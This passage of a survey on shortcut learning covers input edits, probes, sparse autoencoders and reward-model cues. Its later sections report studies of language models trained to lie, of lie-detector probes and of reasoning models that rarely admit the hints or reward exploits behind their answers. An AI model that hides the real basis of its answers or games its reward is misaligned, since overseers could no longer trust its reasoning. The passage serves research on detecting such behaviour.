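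Instead of adding an artificial sound, they chose training recordings in which the target sound occurred together with another real one. They then tested each classifier on recordings with and without the companion sound. The accuracy in this table is the average of the recall for the target sound and for all the other sounds:

| Target and companion sound | Accuracy with companion | Accuracy without companion | Relevant sound on the list |
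|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

The drop in accuracy was statistically significant in every case except the dog and the clock, where the classifier had apparently not learned a shortcut. The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only vaguely. It did not report a clock. Because it doesn't require users to specify which companion sounds to look for, it comes closer than the concept tests to solving the problem of unknown cues.

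The method may have raised false alarms despite these results. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the list included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". Bolaños and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 recordings were labelled with crowd sounds and 15 with music, which can sound like a beep when cut off abruptly. The explosion was probably a misheard burst of applause. They suggest the method may have discovered additional shortcuts, but they did not remove the crowd noise or the music to check.

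The agreement rule can also exclude a correct answer. One of the six models identified the wind in the bird recordings, but the others did not, so "wind" never reached the list.

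## Experiments that edit one feature of the input at a time

Some of the best evidence for shortcuts has come from edits, such as pasting the horse tag onto a car or swapping the side markers on COVID-19 scans. An edit measures reliance directly, because it changes the cue and leaves the rest of the input alone. For a model f and an input x,

effect of the cue = f(x with the cue) − f(x without the cue)

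and researchers average this over many inputs.

Comparing different inputs that happen to have or lack the cue can mislead. In the two-hospital pool, the model that uses only the lungs calls 65% of hospital A's patients sick and 35% of hospital B's, because A has more sick patients. Swapping the markers would not change any of the model's answers, but the gap of 30 percentage points could be mistaken for reliance on the marker.

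It is difficult to change one feature of an input while holding everything else fixed. Researchers cut and paste parts of images, fill in sentence templates, or use a generative model (a program that produces new images or text), and each method can change more than they intended.

### Sentence pairs that share their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used templates to test models that judge whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that the models answered "entailment", meaning yes, whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". Swapping the nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but no longer implies the hypothesis. Because the cue is unchanged, a model that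 uses only the cue will give the same answer to both.

The models were trained on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which Ravuru and Srivastava later found their ten cues. In its training data, 2,158 pairs with complete overlap supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation only in the premise, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

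The resulting test, HANS, has 30 templates with 1,000 pairs each. It covers word overlap in any order and two narrower cases, in which the hypothesis is either an unbroken run of words from the premise or a complete clause of it. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept" but does not imply it.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. Where it gives the wrong answer, accuracy was far lower, and Ravuru and Srivastava found the same pattern with newly trained models:

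| Model | Overlap in any order | Unbroken run of words | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, McCoy and colleagues | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| BERT, Ravuru and Srivastava | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| RoBERTa, Ravuru and Srivastava | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Difficulty alone doesn't explain BERT's failure, because crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%).

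*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, got 98.9% of the "yes" pairs right and 42.3% of the "no" pairs. Researchers had only prompted this model, so it may simply lean towards "yes". HANS alone can't rule that out, since every pair in it has the overlap, but BERT's high score on MNLI rules it out for BERT.

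When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in every category. But when they left out the passive sentences whose answer was "yes", BERT got all of those wrong. The passive sentences they did add all had the answer "no", so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut. The models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) may have learned a shortcut too. They received diagrams of each sentence's meaning instead of its words, and they favoured "entailment" even more than models trained on text, possibly because they matched the labels that the two diagrams shared.

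A cruder edit is to delete every noun, which usually makes it impossible to tell what a sentence is about. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measures how much of a model's above-chance performance remains after this edit. If chance is 33% and accuracy falls from 83% to 58%, the model has kept half. On MNLI, RoBERTa kept 72%, GPT-4o 56% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49%, which suggests that they use other cues or have memorised some of the sentence pairs. But deleting so much also disturbs a model in other ways. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49% is corrected for its bias towards particular answers, and by raw accuracy it kept only 22%.

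### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, taken from the object's own class in one set of pictures and from random classes in another. They made two sets because pasting leaves rough edges, which could lower accuracy even if a network ignored the background. Both sets have them, so the difference in accuracy between the sets measures how much the network relies on the background matching the object.

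ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classified 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with a background from the same class and 76.3% of those with a random one. Without the same-class control, the background would have seemed to account for 19.9 percentage points of lost accuracy instead of 6.0. The gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points across the networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes in the test.

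A small average effect can hide a serious weakness. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network choose the background's class. They searched for the most misleading background for each object, so this is a worst-case figure and is weak evidence of how often such errors would happen in ordinary use.

Newer networks still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including CLIP, on objects placed in increasingly unsuitable scenes. They ranked the scenes by how similarly ten image classifiers represent the object's class and the class of the object originally in the scene. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar scenes. The decline remained in every model after they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible seams. However, the decline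 is an average, and accuracy rose as the mismatch grew for some backgrounds, more often human-related scenes than natural ones.

These numbers can't show whether reliance on backgrounds has grown since 2020, because the two tests use different classes and measure different contrasts.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Fluid in the lungs has no clear outline, so it is hard to edit by cutting and pasting. *RoentMod* describes a program that makes such edits from a written request. It partly covers a real chest X-ray with random noise, then removes the noise in steps, guided by a phrase such as "right upper lobe mass". Adding more noise allows larger changes. The program combines an existing X-ray generator with a general image-editing method, and neither needed further training.

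They used it on 100 X-rays without any recorded disease, adding each of eight conditions in turn. Two radiologists read the 800 edited scans and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the conditions, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of the scans. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which were visible in only 76% and 70%.

They then tested four models that each predict many diseases at once. Adding one disease raised the predicted probability of the others in every model, even for pairs as different as edema (fluid in the lungs) and hernia. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate illness in general with every diagnosis.

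They reported the changes as percentile ranks because the models' probabilities are on different scales. A scan that moves from the 30th to the 80th percentile has passed half of the scans in the dataset, but its predicted probability might have risen only from 1% to 2%. ElixrB, a general-purpose X-ray model, showed some of the largest effects. Its scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the program added other diseases. Ark+ relied least on unrelated diseases, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other conditions by 20 to 58 points.

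The researchers also trained a new model on a mix of real NIH X-rays and edited ones. They report that it had a higher AUC than a similar model trained only on real NIH scans, by 3% to 19% in internal tests and by 1% to 11% for five of six findings in external tests. For edema on NIH scans, the AUC rose from 0.766 to 0.901. On scans from a Spanish hospital, it rose from 0.784 to 0.898 for hernia but fell slightly for lung masses, from 0.841 to 0.833.

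Some of this improvement may be unrelated to shortcuts. The X-ray generator was trained on a large collection from Boston, so the new model indirectly received information from a second hospital, and one of the internal tests used that same collection. Ark+, which was trained on much more real data, still did better than the new model on the external scans for most findings.

### When an edit changes two things

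The editing program had also learned from data in which conditions were correlated. When the researchers asked it to add edema, radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the results. This makes medical sense, because a failing heart often causes edema. But the program also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of the edits for each of the other conditions.

Suppose a model's score for hernia rises from 0.1 to 0.5 after an edit that adds both edema and an enlarged heart. The edema might have caused the whole increase, or the heart might have, or the model might respond only to the combination. More edits of the same kind would measure the total effect more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much each feature contributed. To separate the effects, the researchers would need images with only edema and images with only an enlarged heart. Among the 100 edema edits that the radiologists read,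 only about eight had a normal-sized heart.

The researchers partly addressed this problem by excluding edited scans that looked unrealistic or showed a disease outside the eight they were studying. They also used the radiologists' readings to measure how often each pair of conditions really appeared together. By that standard, a higher score for an enlarged heart after an edema edit is usually correct. They used the same rates as training labels, so an edema edit had a label of about 0.92 for an enlarged heart. A label of 0 would have taught the model to ignore enlarged hearts that were plainly visible.

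These steps make the labels more accurate, but they don't show which of two added conditions raised the score for a third. The researchers found that one model's heatmaps highlighted the added disease instead of the place where the predicted one would normally be. This is consistent with a shortcut, although heatmaps are weak evidence. The editing program may also leave traces that a model can detect but radiologists can't see. A useful control would be to run the same process with a request that adds no disease and check whether the scores still rise.

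Training on the edits also introduced a new correlation. Each request added exactly one disease, and the resulting model tended to score other findings too low when one disease was present.

### Finding and testing cues in text

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole process for text, including the choice of cues:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches of sentence pairs without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word.
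2. A program runs the code on 5,000 training examples and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. For MNLI, 625 proposals became 172 distinct patterns, and the ten with the best scores went forward.
3. A screening test looks at examples where the cue and the label disagree, such as pairs with a negation word that are not contradictions. If the model answers "contradiction" more often there than on pairs without the cue, the cue passes.
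4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue and keep the correct label. The code checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model judges the label without being told what it should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

In this experiment, a cue counts as used if removing it lowers the average probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15.0 points, and removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

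All ten cues passed the screening test for both BERT and RoBERTa, including those that the edits failed to confirm. The screening test can produce false positives because it compares different sentences, which may differ in more than the cue.

A test that fails to confirm that a model uses a cue also doesn't prove that the model ignores it. Neither model seemed to use the contrast between "always" or "every" and "never" or "no", but the test of this cue had only 27 distinct examples. Removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation words. With so few examples, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed in BERT.

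The edits also don't reliably isolate one cue. In one example, the hypothesis was that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because no one knows the style. GPT-4o changed this to say that they "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown", and it also deleted two instances of "all" from the premise. This removed four of the ten cues at once, so the change in BERT's output can't be attributed to any one of them. "Cannot" is also a negation, but the code's list of negation words didn't include it. If BERT treats "cannot" like "not", the edit would understate its reliance on negation.

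Ravuru and Srivastava also removed one cue at a time from online comments labelled as toxic or not. These stricter edits confirmed nine cues for BERT, while the joint edits had confirmed all ten. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from the two tasks and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had properly removed the cue.

Film reviews provided a check for false alarms. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" strongly predicted the labels, but rewriting the reviews to express the same opinion without them hardly changed BERT's predictions. The edits confirmed none of the 13 cues that had enough examples to test. Evidently BERT could recognise the opinion from the rest of the review.

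The code can also sort training examples into groups for deep feature reweighting, the correction that retrains only a network's last layer. On the toxic comments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human-labelled groups. Reweighting didn't work on the sentence pairs, but a different correction using the same cues raised BERT's overall HANS score from 52.4% to 65.0%.

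### Letting the classifier choose the edit

Researchers can look for cues without listing them in advance by searching for a small, realistic edit that changes a classifier's answer, then checking what the edit altered. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the correction method that Delzer and Bender later compared with four others.

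Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise blond hair partly by gender. An image generator changes a picture of a blond woman until the classifier answers "not blond". If the new picture has dark hair, the classifier responded to the intended feature, but if it shows a blond man, the edit has revealed that the classifier also uses gender. A teacher, either a person or another model, compares the two pictures and labels the man as blond. That picture goes into the training data with the teacher's label, and the classifier trains again. The teacher only has to recognise blond hair, so nobody needs to suspect in advance that the classifier uses gender.

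The generator could fail in the same way as the X-ray editor. If it turned blond women into dark-haired men, the new pictures would repeat the correlation between hair color and gender. Bender and colleagues chose a generator designed to avoid this by making small, varied changes.

They also needed a new way to decide when to stop, because ordinary validation pictures may contain the same spurious correlation as the training set. They used the share of edits in which the teacher agrees that the intended feature changed. For example, if 100 edits flip the answer and the teacher agrees that 70 of them changed the hair colour, the score is 70%. This score can reveal a shortcut that validation accuracy misses, if the generator can produce the relevant change and the teacher can recognise it.

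### Cues that nobody proposes

An edit tests only the features that a person or model has selected to change. McCoy and colleagues had to suspect word overlap before they could write the templates for HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o to propose cues, but each cue had to be expressible as a short piece of code, which excludes most differences in topic or style. CFKD does not need a list of cues, but it can make only the changes that its image generator can produce.

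Broad edits cover more unknown cues but give less detail. Replacing a whole background tests everything in it at once, so it doesn't show whether the network used the water, the colour or the horizon.

Editing one feature at a time can also miss a shortcut when the model has a backup cue. Suppose a model calls a patient sick if the scan has either hospital A's marker or hospital A's border. If a scan has both, removing just one doesn't change the prediction, so testing each cue separately would make the model look safe. Only removing both would reveal the shortcut.

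A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery steps on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In the part about safety, an apology or refusal strongly predicted the preferred answer. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns predicted which answer was preferred. That part may have no superficial cues, or it may have cues that the code could not express.

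## Studies of features inside the network

A network's internal activity might reveal cues that nobody thought to edit, because a network that uses a cue has to carry some trace of it from input to output. Recognising the trace is difficult, and so is telling whether it affects the answer.

### Present or used?

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to predict some property of the input. Most probes are linear. If a(x) is the list of numbers that one layer produces for input x, the probe computes

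probability of the property = σ(w · a(x) + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network itself stays as it was. Sutariya and Petersen used a probe when they predicted race from the frozen features of a diagnostic model.

An accurate probe shows that a property is present in the network's activity, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer produces two numbers for each chest X-ray, one for the lungs and one for the hospital marker, and the final layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. A probe could identify the marker every time, yet swapping the marker would not change any diagnosis. A linear probe can also miss a property that the network uses if no straight boundary separates the activity for inputs with the property from the activity for inputs without it.

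*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit for medical images that combines probes with many other checks. It searches a model's representations for information about an attribute, such as sex or race, beyond what the diagnosis explains. On artificial data with no such information, three of its methods raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree eliminated the false alarms.

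On real chest X-rays, the probes detected patients' sex but not their race. Other methods did flag race, and Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode it non-linearly. The evidence for this is weak. In one of the two X-ray collections, 5 of 13 methods flagged race, but only 2 of 10 did once the three unreliable methods were left out. For every network, each method also gave the same results for age as for race, which seems unlikely if the methods were measuring each attribute.

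### A score for single neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, asked whether particular neurons specialise in a cue. For each neuron in the layer before the output, they drew a Grad-CAM heatmap on each of 50 training images and kept only the pixels above a threshold. They also had a mask showing which pixels belonged to the cue. The *neuron spurious score* is

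s = average over images of (highlighted pixels inside the cue ÷ all highlighted pixels)

If a neuron's heatmap highlights 50 pixels and 40 of them lie on the cue, that image contributes 0.8.

One of the datasets Le and colleagues used consisted of photographs of skin lesions. A coloured patch appeared beside 47% of the harmless lesions in the training set and none of the malignant ones. For the test, they inserted patches beside malignant lesions. A convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one, so it relied on the patch.

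Its neurons had scores from 0 to 0.8. The heatmaps of the highest-scoring neurons consistently covered the patch, and those of the lowest-scoring neurons consistently covered the lesion, but many neurons in between switched between the two depending on the image. Disconnecting every neuron with a score above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to only 40%, so most of the reliance on the patch must have passed through neurons that were not specialised in it.

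Last-layer retraining raised the same figure to 71%. Although it set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, the average score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. Evidently the retraining worked by combining the neurons differently, without favouring those that responded to the lesion.

Le and colleagues also looked for the patch in earlier layers. They froze the network's weights and searched for a smaller network inside it that fitted the training data with the patched images removed. The patch had little effect on this smaller network, which classified 49% of malignant lesions correctly without a patch and 45% with one. However, the full network had classified 57% correctly without a patch. The connections that carried the patch had also helped the full network recognise cancer, so the cue and the intended feature were only partly separate.

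They were even harder to separate in a *vision transformer*, which cuts an image into small squares and combines information from all of them through a mechanism called attention. Its average score was only 0.23, and Le and colleagues found no clear set of neurons for the patch, though some attention components linked the patch directly to the lesion. Yet this network relied on the patch more than the convolutional one did, recognising just 16% of malignant lesions that had a patch, so a low score is not evidence that a network is safe.

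The score also has the weaknesses of heatmaps, and someone has to know the cue well enough to outline it. A useful comparison would be the score of a random heatmap, which equals the share of the picture that the cue covers. That score would be high for Waterbirds, the other dataset in the study, because the cue is the background, which covers a large share of the picture.

### Removing a direction

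A more direct way to test whether a network uses a feature is to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) does this with a framework called *Class Artifact Compensation*. Delzer and Bender later compared one version of it, P-ClArC, with other correction methods.

The method starts with some images that contain the cue and some that don't, for example from SpRAy clusters. As in TCAV, a linear classifier gives the cue's direction at one layer, here called v and scaled to length 1. Let z be the average activity of the images without the cue. The method then replaces the activity a of every image with

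a′ = a − [v · (a − z)] v

If v = (0, 1), z = (2, 1) and an image produces (3, 5), the corrected activity is (3, 1). All images now have the same value along v, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell them apart. The other version, A-ClArC, adds the cue to images of other classes and continues training, so that the cue stops predicting the class.

Anders and colleagues applied the projection to images of skin lesions in which brightly coloured plasters appeared beside only one kind of harmless mole. They first added the plaster direction to the network's activity for every image. At a late layer, this raised the average probability assigned to that kind of mole from 0.51 to 0.94 and lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11. At the input layer, it reduced the mole's probability to zero, so the direction there did not usefully represent the plaster.

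Projecting the direction out then reversed most of the damage. This also happened at the input layer, where the probability of the correct class recovered from 0.38 to 0.83. The recovery is weak evidence about what the direction means, because removing what was just added tends to restore the original output regardless. The results on unaltered photographs are more informative. After correction at the late layer, the plaster became less important in the heatmaps and the mole more important, but after correction at a middle layer, the mole often became less important too.

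The direction for a cue can also include other features. In ImageNet, some pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl) had rounded corners, but all of these showed the same person in the same blue stole. When Anders and colleagues removed the "rounded corners" direction at a late layer, the stole became less important and the corners became more important. In a model that predicted gender from faces, the direction for shirt collars also seemed to include uncovered ears. The example pictures for that direction were all of men, and for women with collars the correction often failed to make the collar less important. So if removing a direction changes a prediction, the network was using something along that direction, but it may not be the cue the researchers named.

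### Sparse autoencoders

The neuron score and the projection both start from a known cue. *Sparse autoencoders* divide a network's activity into candidate features before anyone has decided what to look for. They are popular for language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity x of one of its parts.
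2. Train a second network to convert each x into a much longer list of numbers f1, f2, f3 and so on, most of them zero for any given text.
3. Require the second network to rebuild x from that list, as x = f1v1 + f2v2 + … + b + ε. Each v is a direction, b is a constant and ε is the part it fails to rebuild.
4. Read the texts that produce the highest values of each feature, and give the feature a label such as "female pronouns".

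Training minimises the squared size of ε plus a penalty proportional to |f1| + |f2| + …, and this penalty keeps most features at zero. Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and x = (2.2, 1.6). Adding 2.2 times the first direction to 1.6 times the third gives x, with coefficients that sum to 3.8. Adding the first direction to twice the second also gives x, but the coefficients sum to 3, so the penalty is lower. The objective doesn't refer to human concepts, so whether the features match any has to be tested.

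### A person judges the features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to correct a linear classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier was built on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could fit the labels using either profession or gender.

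Their method, SHIFT, first finds the features that affect the classifier's output. The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's error when that feature is set to zero:

effect of fi = error(x with fi = 0) − error(x)

Testing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Marks and colleagues approximated the effects with gradients, in much the same way as integrated gradients. This left 67 features. They then read the texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

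| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without them, then trained further on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time. The corrected classifier came close to that rate, and after further training it performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Removing whole neurons worked much less well, even though Marks and colleagues chose the neurons using labels that SHIFT doesn't need.

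The information for this correction came from the judgement of the people reading the features, and from the general web text they read, where gender and profession vary separately. The biased data could not have supplied it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the choice of text matters. Suppose a translation model has a neuron that makes it use masculine words, and in the texts used to study it all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron could stand for "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or for "male", which would not. Only texts with doctors who are not men, or men who are not doctors, can show which it is.

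SHIFT is probably the best evidence that internal features can separate cues that can't be separated using the training data alone. But Marks and colleagues planted the correlation themselves, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of words. Someone who didn't know what was wrong with the classifier might do worse, particularly with an unfamiliar cue. The autoencoders also did not account for 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and a cue could remain in that part.

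Later studies improved the method on the same biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders specialised for the subject raised accuracy in predicting profession by 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy on three language models, with fewer features and much less computing time. Neither result shows whether people could recognise a less obvious cue.

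### Would a simpler probe do?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that use autoencoder features with simpler methods, such as an ordinary linear probe, on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on validation data. They chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and including these probes among the options slightly lowered the average score on test data. Autoencoder probes also gave no average advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

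One probing task was to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single autoencoder feature did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, a spurious correlation that nobody had planted. They then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million pieces of general text and found that it also responded most to punctuation, so this simpler method would have led to the same discovery.

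In another task, a feature's label was misleading. The feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, and its automatically generated description was "mentions of living rooms", so anyone using SHIFT would have kept it. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English words rather than their meaning.

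They also tried a step similar to SHIFT, in which a language model judged which of eight features were relevant. Dropping the less relevant ones raised the AUC on altered text by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the probes had lost when the text was altered.

These results are compatible with those of Marks and colleagues. A probe needs only one good direction to predict a label, but SHIFT has to split a classifier's evidence into parts that a person can accept or reject, which an ordinary probe doesn't do. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but their comparison suggests trying the simple probe first when looking for a cue in a dataset.

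### Cues in the data that train assistants

Developers train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, which scores answers. The reward model learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers. If people tend to prefer answers with headings and lists, it may learn to reward that formatting. A chatbot trained on its scores will then use more headings and lists, whether or not the content improves.

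*SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for this problem. The researchers generated pairs of answers that differed in format or style, found the features that differed between the two versions, and suppressed those features while the reward model scored answers. Like the projection in P-ClArC, the suppression needs no retraining and tests whether the model was using the features. However, the answers in each pair must differ only in format or style. If the version with headings is also clearer, some of the suppressed features may represent clarity.

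*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes unstable preferences to over-reliance on certain features. Unstable judgements produced a different pattern in the autoencoder's features than stable ones did, so the researchers could detect them and intervene without retraining the reward model. They propose monitoring these features during chatbot training to catch the problem before the chatbot learns to exploit it.

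Rewards can also mislead researchers when they serve as labels. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) sorts 2,000 samples of a model's reasoning into "good" and "bad" by their reward. A feature that separates the two sets might represent sound reasoning, or it might represent whether the model finished its solution, the confound in the paper's title.

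### When the probe learns a shortcut

A probe is a trained model, so it can learn a shortcut from its own training data. This matters most for probes meant to detect lies. Researchers typically train them on examples in which a language model follows instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the honest and dishonest examples can differ in wording and topic as well as in truth.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) isolated the problem in a small game. A language model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to predict the secret number from conversations with allies only could learn either the true number or the answer the game calls for, because the two differ only in conversations with rivals.

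After training by reward, the model Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, meaning it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The probe's AUCs for the truth and for the required answer must add up to 1 in these conversations, so its AUC for the required answer was 0.994. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation detected the truth with an AUC of 1.000, so the first probe's low AUC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

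The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the improvement. The prompt also stated the secret number, so the probe may have detected only a copy of it. Jayabahu claims only that the information was still there, not that the model used it.

The fault doesn't always appear. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the number was, and for them the probes trained on conversations with allies had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The training labels had left open what the probe would learn, another case of underspecification. In another test, Jayabahu compared two probes that differed only in the wording of the instructions in their training data. Both were perfect on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986.

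Published detectors have similar weaknesses. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on deceptive AI, tested deception probes on honest text that resembled deception. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive, for example when someone was being sarcastic or reciting a text.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes against three specific cues. In each test, they reversed a correlation that might hold in the probes' training data:

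- *Likelihood.* True answers are usually the ones a model is more likely to give. Here, earlier examples in the prompt rewarded false answers, which made a false answer more likely.
- *Belief.* The model played a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, so a true statement contradicted the character's belief.
- *Compliance.* Honest answers usually follow instructions. Here, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it.

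Every probe failed at least one test. von Klinski and colleagues also built a more natural dataset of 8,916 answers from three language models, half of them given in the role of someone who rejects established facts, such as a flat-earther. At first, the instructions alone were enough to identify the false answers, because only those answers followed instructions to adopt a character. The researchers removed this cue by placing the true answers after the same role-playing instructions as the false ones, and many of the probes then failed.

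The researchers trained a new probe on simple facts and on examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction. The new probe passed all three tests and separated true from false answers better than the eight earlier probes. Since the same team designed both the probe and the tests, it would be worth trying the probe on cues the team did not consider.

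## Tests of whether language models state the cue they used

Probes and sparse features require access to a network's internal activity. A language model can also explain its answer in words, either when asked for its reasons or in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anyone can read this text, but it may leave out a cue that affected the answer.

### Inserting a hint

Researchers usually test for such omissions by inserting a cue into the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a typical procedure:

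1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If a hint changes 40 of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 60 answers because the hint apparently had no effect on them.

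In an early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) began prompts with a few worked examples in which the right option was always "(A)". The models tended to follow this cue, choosing "(A)" on a new question and writing reasoning that supported it. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Across the cues they tried, which included a user's suggested answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. They reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

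Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, later checked 1,040 such answers by hand, from GPT-3.5 and retrained versions of it. The reasoning never mentioned most of the cues, and no cue was mentioned more than 14% of the time. The reasoning could still look sensible. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants when it was given no cue, but that oil breaks down and adds nutrients when a cue pointed to a different option.

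### Models trained to reason at length

Newer *reasoning models* learn to write long chains of thought, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six types of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model acknowledged this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

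Young then used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One type, a visual pattern, moved the hinted option to position (A) and rarely changed an answer. For the other five, Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. One was to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models:

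| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
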